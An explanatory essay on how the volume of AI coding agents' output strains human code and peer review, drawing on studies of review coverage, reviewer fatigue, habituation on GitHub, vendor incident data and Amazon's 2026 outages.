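# Quality, safety and publication standards for high-volume AI agent output, and the limits of human review

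## What human review does and why its capacity is limited

In human review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work, usually before other people rely on it. Software teams, scientific journals, encyclopedias and newspapers all use some form of it, and most of their procedures date from a time when producing the work took longer than checking it. AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out many-step tasks with little human input, have changed that. An agent can read a codebase, change several files, run the tests and submit the result. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) describes how a developer can have one agent work on a bug, another on a new feature and a third on checking existing code at the same time. The number of people who can judge the results has not grown as fast.

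Code review mostly happens on platforms such as GitHub, where teams keep their shared codebases, or repositories. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then proposes one or more commits to the project as a pull request, which others can examine. The project's maintainers are the people who can merge a pull request, or accept it into the shared codebase. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, many maintainers are volunteers.

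Other fields have their own forms of review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to researchers in the same area, who advise an editor on whether to publish it. In a newsroom, an editor corrects a reporter's text and shares the blame for any errors. On wikis and forums, contributions often appear at once, and moderators later remove whatever breaks the rules.

### More than catching errors

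*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists the jobs that code review does at once: finding defects, keeping changes in line with the design, protecting security and maintainability, passing on knowledge, and settling who owns the code and who answers for it. Some of these have nothing to do with correctness. Maintainers should sometimes refuse a bug-free change because they would have to look after a feature that hardly anyone wants, and a correct paper can be too trivial to publish.

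Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team, a benefit that is easy to overlook until it is lost. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads in which developers discuss review. A recurring worry is "comprehension debt", meaning code that works but that nobody on the team understands because nobody read it closely when it came in. This becomes a problem when someone has to repair or extend the code. The study is evidence of what developers believe and argue, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as one for others to test.

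*The End of Code Review* (2026), by contrast, argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, including sharing knowledge, because an agent can write explanations and architectural summaries on demand. But producing explanations doesn't ensure that anyone reads them, and a team can have a perfect summary of a system that none of its members could debug.

Responsibility is even harder to hand over. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a programmer, starts from the premise that machines cannot be accountable. It concludes that whoever is responsible for the software has to understand it, and so remains the bottleneck however fast the code arrives. A company could take responsibility as a whole, as a factory does for faulty cloth without holding any one weaver responsible, but the essay leaves open how that would work for software.

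### How fast output has grown

GitHub's activity shows the growth most clearly. GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026), its annual activity report, on 28 October 2026. According to Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026), yearly commits rose from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to above 40% in September. The September total was 110 million, about six times the March number.

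Monthly commit counts are less reliable. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) gave 2.9 billion as the latest monthly level, while Kumari reports 7.38 billion for September. The gap is so large that the two sources probably count commits differently.

All of this is activity, which is a poor proxy for reviewers' workload. A commit can change one line or thousands. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of the Octoverse report, adds that about 55% of commits since June came from new repositories, many of which presumably have a single owner and no reviewer. But 87% of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest, so agents' pull requests may well take longer to read.

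In a study that Bhati summarises, Demirer, Musolff and Yang used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate that the move to autonomous agents had raised commits by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. Review is a plausible reason that releases grew so much less than commits, though testing, integration and lack of demand for more software could each account for part of the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that human code review had become its constraint.

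### The arithmetic of missed errors

The number of errors that reviewers miss depends on how many items arrive, what share of them are faulty, and the detection rate, which is the share of faults that reviewers find.

Escaped errors = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. A team receives 100 changes a week, of which 5% are faulty, and its reviewers catch 60% of the faults, so 2 faulty changes go through. Then the team adopts agents, and the volume rises to 300 changes a week. If the reviewers still catch 60% of the faults, 6 faulty changes go through. But the same people now have to read three times as much in the same hours. If they catch only 40% of the faults and miss the other 60%, 9 faulty changes go through each week (300 × 0.05 × 0.6), which is 4.5 times as many as before on three times the volume.

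To get back to missing two faults a week at the new volume, the reviewers would have to catch 13 of the 15, or 87%, while reading three times as fast.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents write worse code than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular repositories contained security smells (patterns that often go with a vulnerability) no more often than human ones. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding-agent sessions in which agent-written code had more vulnerabilities than human code. But even if agents made errors at the same rate as people, higher volume would let more errors through review. If volume tripled and detection stayed at 60%, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.7% to keep the number of escaped errors constant.

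The reviewers could also keep their old pace. Review coverage is the share of items that at least one human examined before acceptance. If the team reads 100 of the 300 changes as carefully as before and accepts the others unread, coverage is one third. If the 15 faults are spread evenly, the reviewers see five and catch three, so 12 get through. In this example, skimming every change catches more faults than reading a third of them carefully.

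Developers in Agarwal and colleagues' study give two reasons to assume that detection falls as volume rises. Reviewers under load skim instead of reading, and after weeks of this they tire and care less. Both reasons are plausible, but they are reports from practice. The 60% and 40% detection rates above are placeholders. Researchers can measure actual rates by planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers find.

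### The arithmetic of waiting

Overload also costs time. Take one reviewer who can handle 110 items a week on average. Items arrive at random moments, and some take longer than others, also at random. For this simplest case, queueing theory gives the average time an item spends in the system, waiting and review together, as

Average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The numbers are again illustrative, with hours for a 40-hour week.

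| Arrivals per week | Reviewer busy | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 73% | 0.03 weeks (about 1.3 hours) | 2.7 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.1 weeks (4 hours) | 10 |
| 108 | 98% | 0.5 weeks (20 hours) | 54 |
| 120 | always | no limit | grows by about 10 a week |

Increasing arrivals from 100 to 108, or by 8%, makes the delay five times as long because random arrivals come in bunches. Reviewers clear these bunches during quiet spells, which a reviewer who is busy 98% of the time rarely has. Above 110 arrivals, the backlog grows for as long as the excess lasts.

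*The Final Bottleneck* mentions OpenClaw, an open-source agent project that had more than 2,500 open pull requests when the essay appeared. While a pull request waits, the codebase changes, and eventually nobody can merge it without redoing part of the work. By then, its author may have lost interest.

When a queue keeps growing, most reviewers speed up. This shortens the delay but lowers the detection rate in the first formula, and a lower detection rate is much harder to see than a delay.

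Adding reviewers helps only if it relieves the bottleneck. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8%, and the number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule that drew authors into reviewing. But the number of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh reviewers' reports against each other and help decide on submissions, grew by only 31.9%, so the number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

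### Why submitting now costs less than checking

GitHub's February 2026 post *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says, "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Review still takes a lot of effort because the reviewer has to work out what the author was trying to do and then whether the work does it. A reviewer can ask a colleague about their code, but developers in Agarwal and colleagues' material complain that there may be nobody to ask about an agent's code, since no person decided why it was written that way. In research, checking means going through a proof, rerunning an analysis or repeating an experiment.

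Producing a contribution and reviewing it also fall to different people. A contributor may get public credit for an accepted change or a vulnerability report, while the maintainer has to validate it and then maintain the code. GitHub believes most contributors act in good faith, which seems right, but that doesn't reduce the time needed to review their work.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models how a reader decides whether to ignore a scientific paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. The reader knows the author's reputation, meaning the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A correct result is worth V to the reader, a wrong one does damage D, and a check uses resources worth c. The reader does best to ignore papers by authors whose reputation is below c/V, trust papers by those at or above 1 − c/D, and check the rest.

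Set V at 1 and D at 2. If a check takes attention worth 0.2, readers check everyone with a reputation between 0.2 and 0.9. As papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same hours of attention, and each hour becomes more valuable. When a check takes attention worth 0.5, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. At two thirds it closes, leaving newcomers unread and established writers unchecked. Readers' total attention is fixed, so the number of papers they check never falls, but the share they check heads towards zero.

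This result is a theorem that depends on its assumptions, the strongest being that attention stays fixed. Kuhle cites one experiment consistent with it, in which Huber and colleagues (2022) gave referees the same paper under different names. 23% recommended rejection when it carried only the name of a Nobel laureate, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it carried only the name of a junior co-author. In the model, if AI reduces the attention needed for a check proportionally faster than it reduces the effort of writing, the band widens again, and both newcomers and established authors get more scrutiny.

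Easier production also weakens a signal that reviewers used to rely on. A well-organised paper once took weeks of work and a fair amount of knowledge. Faking one without that knowledge took so much effort that few people bothered, so a tidy manuscript was decent evidence of a serious author. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes authorship as a costly signal of seriousness, and attributes the failure of the old filters to the loss of that cost. Peer review and journal prestige work as before, but with less information. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) presents a general economic model in which a signal's credibility depends on differences in cost between stronger and weaker senders. If a language model lets careful and careless authors produce equally fluent text in the same time, fluency no longer helps reviewers tell them apart.

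In the days of mailing lists, the effort of contributing acted as a filter. GitHub acknowledges that it also kept out many people whom projects would have welcomed, and that many projects worked hard to lower the barrier.

Polish may now mislead reviewers. Developers in Agarwal and colleagues' study describe reviewers who relax when they see clean, idiomatic code and approve it faster. The faults that remain in such code are often silent defects, which pass the available tests and show up only on closer examination.

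### When the reviewer stops looking

Habituation is a drop in scrutiny after reviewers have seen many similar items, most of which turned out fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss problems it failed to flag. Gan and Gan, citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, write that experts also show automation bias and that training and instructions have not prevented it.

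Neither leaves much of a trace. A platform records an approval the same way whether the reviewer spent an hour on the change or four seconds. Researchers therefore use rough proxies, such as counts of substantive reviews, in which a human wrote at least one comment, and silent approvals, in which a human approved without commenting. But a silent approval can follow a careful reading of a change that had nothing wrong with it.

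### Four responses

Organisations under this pressure keep adopting the same few remedies. They limit submissions, require more work from submitters, automate checks, or review only part of the material. Most combine several of these.

Limiting intake reduces the volume in the first formula and the arrivals in the second. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to existing collaborators or turn them off. Pi, an open-source project that *The Final Bottleneck* cites, automatically closes pull requests from anyone who is not already a trusted contributor. A submission cap is milder and limits how many items one person may submit in a period or have open at once. GitHub concedes that these restrictions most affect first-time contributors acting in good faith. Projects need these newcomers in order to have maintainers in ten years.

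Asking more of submitters restores some of the effort that submitting used to take. GitHub has considered letting projects require a linked issue, a prior description of the problem, before anyone can open a pull request, but an agent can write the issue as well. A requirement separates good submissions from poor ones only if it is harder to meet with poor work. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* finds that once hard evidence is enough to deter imitators, good senders no longer need to put effort into polish. For a pull request, a failing test that the maintainer can run in a minute is more useful evidence than a page of explanation.

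Automated review is the examination of an item by an AI system instead of, or before, a human. Its most limited form is triage, a quick first sorting of incoming items by validity and urgency. *The End of Code Review* argues that automated review should entirely replace human review of agents' code, because human review provides no real assurance and cannot keep up. It is hard to dispute that human review cannot keep up, but Bhati asks what independent evidence is left if one model writes a change and another approves it. Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kuhle cites a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 language models, in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

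Good automated checks can also weaken the skills of the people who back them up. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a numerical model of two hypothetical organisations, each of which decides how much checking practice to fund. The one with the better automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the other. Because human skill adds so little during that time, that organisation stops funding practice, and when the checker first fails it detects 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for the other. The closest real-world evidence comes from medicine, where the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth without AI help fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their centres introduced AI-assisted detection. That study was observational, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

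Finally, reviewers can choose which changes to read instead of reading them all. Bhati favours matching the scrutiny to the risk, so that a change to a sensitive system gets independent analysis, extra tests and a review by the code's owner, while a correction to the documentation gets far less. Partial reading did poorly above, where the faults were spread evenly, but it can do better if the team picks the riskier changes. If the 100 changes it picks out of 300 contain 12 of the 15 faults, careful reading at 60% catches about seven and lets about eight through, compared with the nine that escaped when reviewers skimmed all 300. The two methods catch equal numbers when the chosen changes contain ten faults, so a team that cannot tell in advance where at least two thirds of its faults will be is better off skimming everything.

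## Software companies where output outgrew review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling productivity within twelve months by using AI. Success was measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's repositories and logs of AI tool use to trace what happened to output and review.

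The unnamed company in the study sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It paid for AI coding tools without capping anyone's use, and many of its repositories were new. These conditions suit AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound, not an industry average.

### Measuring the rise in output

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past, because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they used AI, which would have skewed a simple comparison of users with non-users. They took the change in a developer's monthly output after first using AI and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Since developers started at different times, this method,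 called a staggered difference-in-differences design, can separate the effect of the tools from events that affected everyone at once, such as the target itself.

In simplified form, the stricter of their two main models is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + β₁ × (1 if using AI, otherwise 0) + β₂ × log(1 + AI-written lines to date) + noise

β₁ came out at 0.11, so a developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI. β₂ was 0.025, which means that each doubling of a developer's accumulated AI-written lines went with roughly another 1.7%. The doublings add up. At the usage levels of April 2026, the model puts output at 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

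The raw numbers rose more, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. It is uncertain how much of that increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two alternative estimators, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give smaller effects, and one of those effects is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers had to deal with the additional pull requests whatever the cause.

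The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Lines changed per developer per month rose about 2.4 times, so the increase in pull requests understates how much more code there was to review.

### Where the extra review went

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, and the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The figures imply that the number of active developers also grew by about half, so a lack of hiring doesn't explain the increase. When the same people write and review code, doubling each person's output doubles each person's reviewing, and adding more people who do both doesn't reduce the load per reviewer.

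The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive review fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because the total tripled, these shares conceal what happened to the absolute numbers. If the company had started with 100 pull requests, the figures would work out roughly like this:

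| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose by two thirds, close to what 50% more reviewers would produce at the old pace. He and colleagues confirm this for individual reviewers: the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Kuhle's model of readers with fixed attention predicts much the same pattern. Most of the extra pull requests went through with a silent approval or no human review, and the number with no human review grew about ninefold. An automated reviewer had probably checked most of those, since at most 16% of all pull requests can have had neither human nor automated review.

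Waiting times rose as the queueing arithmetic implied, then appeared to recover. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of pull requests went from first commit to merge or closure. It rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. But for pull requests that received a substantive review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer pull requests went through this slower process. Late in the period, the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval, so a manager watching only the overall figure would have thought the delays were resolving themselves.

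The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by the end about 90% carried the label. After adjusting for size, labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Reviewers apparently needed longer to satisfy themselves about this code.

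He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth alongside any output target, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that nobody looks at. The company measured success by counting merged pull requests, a count that showed none of the changes in review.

### What flat reverts can hide

If thinner review had let a lot of bad code through, developers would probably have undone or repaired more of it. He and his colleagues found that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of the total. They also checked whether developers who opened an AI-labelled pull request went on to open a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Bug fixes followed AI-labelled pull requests more often than others, by 5.3 percentage points within a week, but so did new features, by 4.8 points.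 Developers who opened AI-labelled pull requests were more active in general, with no sign that they were especially busy fixing bugs.

This is decent evidence that quality didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that nothing got worse. Unreviewed changes had multiplied, and if many of them had broken the product, someone would have reverted them.

A revert requires somebody to notice the fault, trace it to a particular change and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. Silent defects don't lead to reverts because nobody notices them, and people have fewer chances to notice them when they read less of the code. A team that has built other work on top of the faulty code will usually write a correction instead of a revert. The share of pull requests that are reverts can also fall while the number of reverts grows. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer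 rose 1.8 times.

More fundamentally, the test of follow-up fixes provides little evidence about the effect of laxer review. It compares AI-labelled pull requests with other pull requests from the same author and month, and the two kinds were about equally likely to get a human review. If review became laxer for all code, both kinds would get worse and the comparison would show no difference. The test can detect whether AI code needs more repair than human code under the same review, but it counts only fixes by the original author, in the same repository, within two weeks.

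However, the study's model estimates that at April 2026 usage, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than pull requests in general, which could be a sign of lower quality. The extra fixes may have cleared a backlog of old defects or repaired new ones. The researchers could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also sorted pull requests by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which could account for part of the rise. They conclude that they found no sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out some harm to it, which seems right.

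A more optimistic explanation for the flat reverts is that many of the lost human comments had never caught serious defects, or that automated reviewers caught the same defects. Choosing between the explanations would require measured detection rates for both human and automated reviewers, which repository records do not contain.

### What reviewers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on reviewers' own accounts, which can capture fatigue that repository logs don't record. The reviewers worked at a large multinational software company with generous access to AI. The study does not name the company, but Newman did the work as an intern at Microsoft, where the three co-authors work. Newman first interviewed 24 developers, mostly chosen for having commented on the most pull requests in recent weeks. The team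 then emailed a survey to a random sample of people who had recently commented on code and received 2,590 usable responses, a rate of about 9%.

The survey branched, so each person saw only some of the questions. The answers below come from 322 developers who had worked in the field before AI-assisted coding and could compare work before and after it. The remaining respondents in each row were neutral.

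| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted toward higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Review feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| I feel more mentally drained by review | 56% | 24% |
| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
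| Review is less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The result in the last row is statistically inconclusive, so it doesn't clearly support the fear of "comprehension debt" common in developers' online discussions. One interviewee, however, said review was their main way of knowing what was happening in the product, so they hesitated to let their own review agent run unattended.

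Most respondents (56%) said that keeping up with reviews had become more difficult, while 22% said it had become easier. Oversized pull requests were more frequent than before for 60% and less frequent for 13%. At least half the time, 35% said, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. This had become more common according to 47% and less common according to 19%. Respondents also felt more pressure to hurry. One interviewee complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review."

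Newman and colleagues attribute the shift towards design and intent to two different causes. Some interviewees trusted automated review to deal with small faults and were glad to spend their time on whether a change made sense. Others had stopped reading line by line because there was too much to read. High-level review has also become harder because reviewers can rely less on the author. 49% said that authors who could not explain or justify their code had become more common, while 26% said less common. Reviewers used to read work less closely when its author had a good record. One said that every pull request now needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's, since they could not tell how closely the author had looked at it.

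Reading for intent will miss some faults. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team discovered this only after merging it. Of the respondents, 40% said they saw this kind of subtly incorrect code more often than before, and 26% said less often. The shift to reading for intent may also explain some of the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, because a reviewer who checks only the design of a small bug fix will often have nothing to write. But it is unlikely to explain most of them, given how many reviewers said they were skimping.

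### AI review and keeping up

At this company, 82% of people had already personally used AI to review code, and 93% had seen a review bot comment on pull requests in their queue. Most liked it, with 78% saying it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying it had made them faster.

Yet Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. This held for all four of their measures of use and exposure, both for current difficulty and for difficulty compared with the past. On one measure, having ever used AI for review, users reported slightly more difficulty.

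The most likely explanation for that last result is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day. The comparison also covers colleagues at a single company, where users and non-users of the tools face the same high volume of pull requests, so it cannot show how bad things would be if nobody had the tools. But it is evidence against the idea that giving reviewers an AI assistant solves the problem. Reviewers spend the time they save on each pull request on the next one in the queue, and some of it on checking the assistant. Fifty-four percent said the AI's comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time, 53% found the comments too long or complex that often, and 46% worried that often that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

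### What a survey can establish

Fatigue is something people experience, so asking them is a reasonable way to measure it, and the answers are too lopsided to be due to chance. The size of the change is less certain, because people were comparing the present with their memory of a time before AI-assisted coding, and the 91% who didn't reply may differ from those who did. The most overloaded people may have been too busy to reply, or more likely to reply because they wanted to complain.

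The interview and survey results also differed in places. Interviewees, who had the heaviest loads, described authors' agents repeating the same mistakes from one pull request to the next. In the survey, more people said repeated mistakes had become less common (32%) than more common (24%). Respondents also said that descriptions lacking the necessary context had become less of a problem, which makes sense because AI tools readily write descriptions. Newman and colleagues suggest that the problems fall mostly on the reviewers with the most to read. If so, a company that relies on average survey responses will underestimate the strain on the few people it depends on most.

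Surveys cannot count the errors that reviewers miss, because reviewers cannot report what they did not notice. Reviewers who believe that AI has improved their reviews may be right, or they may feel better informed while catching fewer errors.

### What reviewers say would help

Newman and colleagues asked which measures had helped or would help most, apart from using AI to review. These were the most popular, along with two that drew less support than one might expect:

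| Measure | Among the two most helpful | Had used it or seen it used |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting | 27% | 41% |
| Give reviewers the author's intent and the decisions behind the change | 26% | 36% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 19% | 40% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 16% | 27% |
| Require a pull request to be finished before asking for review | 15% | 41% |
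| Block pull requests above a certain size or complexity | 11% | 18% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 11% | 31% |

The top two measures and the fifth move work from the reviewer back to the author, who has time to spare because the agent wrote the code. That is sensible, but agents can do much of this work too. In the question about AI review, the favourite measure was also a pre-review step, and 69% had used it. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to go through rounds of AI review first, but warn that an author's review may not replace a second person's perspective. Enforcing these steps also takes effort. One engineering manager asks the team to run its review agent before submitting, then puts the same question to the AI to check whether they did.

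Survey respondents showed little enthusiasm for size limits, even though oversized pull requests were their most frequent complaint. A limit could produce more pull requests, each with its own overhead, and some large changes are hard to split. Adding people or hours may rank low because companies seldom offer enough of either.

Reviewers had also begun to ration their attention without waiting for a policy. Fifty-seven percent had become more selective about what they examined within a pull request, and 36% adjusted their attention to the pull request's risk. These are all opinions about what works. The study did not test whether any measure reduces missed errors or even review hours, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge.

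### Why one vendor finds more incidents

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), by Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, describes much worse results than He and colleagues do. It draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Analysts compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), published in August and updated in September, gives newer figures from the most recent twelve months of data.

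| Change from low to high AI use | Analysis of March 2026 | Newer figures |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |

An incident here is a failure in a system that people are using, such as an outage. The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is the most alarming figure in the table and the least trustworthy. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% in the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but Faros also reports that merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. The incident figures probably come from different sets of teams, or from averages inflated by a few teams that started with very few incidents. The bug figures are more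 consistent. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, which fits a 28.7% rise per pull request and a modest rise in pull requests.

Faros takes the drop to 14.5% as a sign that individual changes have become safer than they were during the first rush to adopt AI. That may be true, but the newer data cover only the past year, when many teams probably already used a good deal of AI even in their quarters of lowest use. A small increase from a poor starting point could leave the level as high as before. The rise in bugs per pull request is also larger than it was in the earlier data, which counts somewhat against the claim.

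Faros' findings differ from those of He and colleagues partly because the two measured different things. He and colleagues counted reverts and quick follow-up fixes, while Faros counted bugs and incidents, which can surface months later and don't necessarily lead to a revert. On the most comparable measure, their results may be close. In He and colleagues' model, bug fixes grew about 45% more than pull requests as a whole, which is near Faros' latest figure for bugs per pull request. A fix is not the same as a newly found bug, and the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to hesitate before treating the academic study as a rebuttal.

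The methods differ too. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same months. Faros compared low-use and high-use quarters within companies. Since AI use rose over time almost everywhere, its result also reflects anything else that changed over those two years, such as a growing customer base or better recording of incidents. Faros did not adjust bugs or incidents for the size of pull requests, leaving that for future editions of its report. It also published only measures that correlated with AI use to a statistically significant degree, so it would have left out any measure that stayed flat, as reverts did in He and colleagues' study.

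Faros also has a commercial interest in its conclusions. It says companies should fix the problem at the point where AI writes the code, by giving agents better context and guardrails, and that they need visibility into their engineering data. It sells products for both. This doesn't make its figures wrong. Nor can an academic study of one unusually favourable company show that the rest of the industry is fine. The direction of the bug figures is plausible, but their sizes deserve little weight.

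Both sources agree that more code is being merged unread. Faros counts only merges with neither human nor automated review, which is a stricter category than merges without human review. It reports a 76.3% increase but no starting level, so a team's share of such merges could have risen from 2% to 3.5% or from 20% to 35%.

### Amazon's outages and a disputed sign-off rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents within a week, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document for the meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted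 changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document, and the later one omitted the reference to these changes.

Amazon publicly called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the error spread further than they should have. The company has offered no data that would let outsiders check the causes. Some of the apparent contradiction may be a matter of wording, since an engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. It remains unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect, and there is no evidence of how it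 affected the number of outages.

The evidence is stronger for a temporary slowdown. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports, citing internal documents, that Amazon added "controlled friction" to software changes for 90 days across some 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. This is compatible with Amazon's denial, because the reset applies to changes based on the importance of the system, whether or not AI was involved.

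That is the better criterion on practical grounds. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes sends more work to senior engineers, who are already the scarcest reviewers. Someone also has to decide what counts as AI-assisted, and the category soon includes most changes. At He and colleagues' company, such a rule would have covered about 90% of all pull requests by April 2026.

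## Reviewers of agents' code on GitHub

Public repositories record who reviewed each change, when, and what they decided, so researchers can follow the same reviewer for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) follows 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, ending in July 2025.

The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests used in much of the research in this area. Yu and colleagues used projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users add to bookmark projects they like. The agents were mainly GitHub's Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

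### Approval rises with experience

A reviewer on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in date order and compared the first half with the second. The share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Both halves contain the same people, so an influx of lenient newcomers cannot explain the rise. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The median reviewer had only 17 reviews in total, so many of these individual shifts are probably noise.

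A finer comparison numbers each person's reviews from first to latest and sorts them into tenths by experience. Approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, with a few dips on the way, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments (remarks attached to a particular line of code) fell 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. The median wait between a pull request's opening and its review grew from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half.

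The approval rates look low because a reviewer may comment on a change several times before approving it. There were about 3.6 reviews for every approval in the first tenth and 2.4 in the last. These reviewers were reaching approval in fewer steps, with about half as many inline comments per approval, and were not necessarily accepting changes they would once have turned down.

Approval rates fell for human-written changes while they rose for agents' changes. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of people's pull requests in the same repositories. In January 2025, 37.8% of these reviews ended in approval, compared with 30.7% for agents' pull requests. By June, the rate for people's pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents.

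### Trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code is usually fine, which would justify their growing trust. They may have had too much to review. Or habituation may have made them less careful.

Workload is the natural explanation for the longer delays, but it explains the approvals less well. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it. Overloaded reviewers would presumably also have hurried through people's pull requests, yet approval of those fell. This comparison is loose, however, because it uses monthly averages; only 26 reviewers had enough data to be compared with their own past. Approval of people's pull requests could also have fallen because agents took over the easier tasks, leaving people with work that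 was harder to approve.

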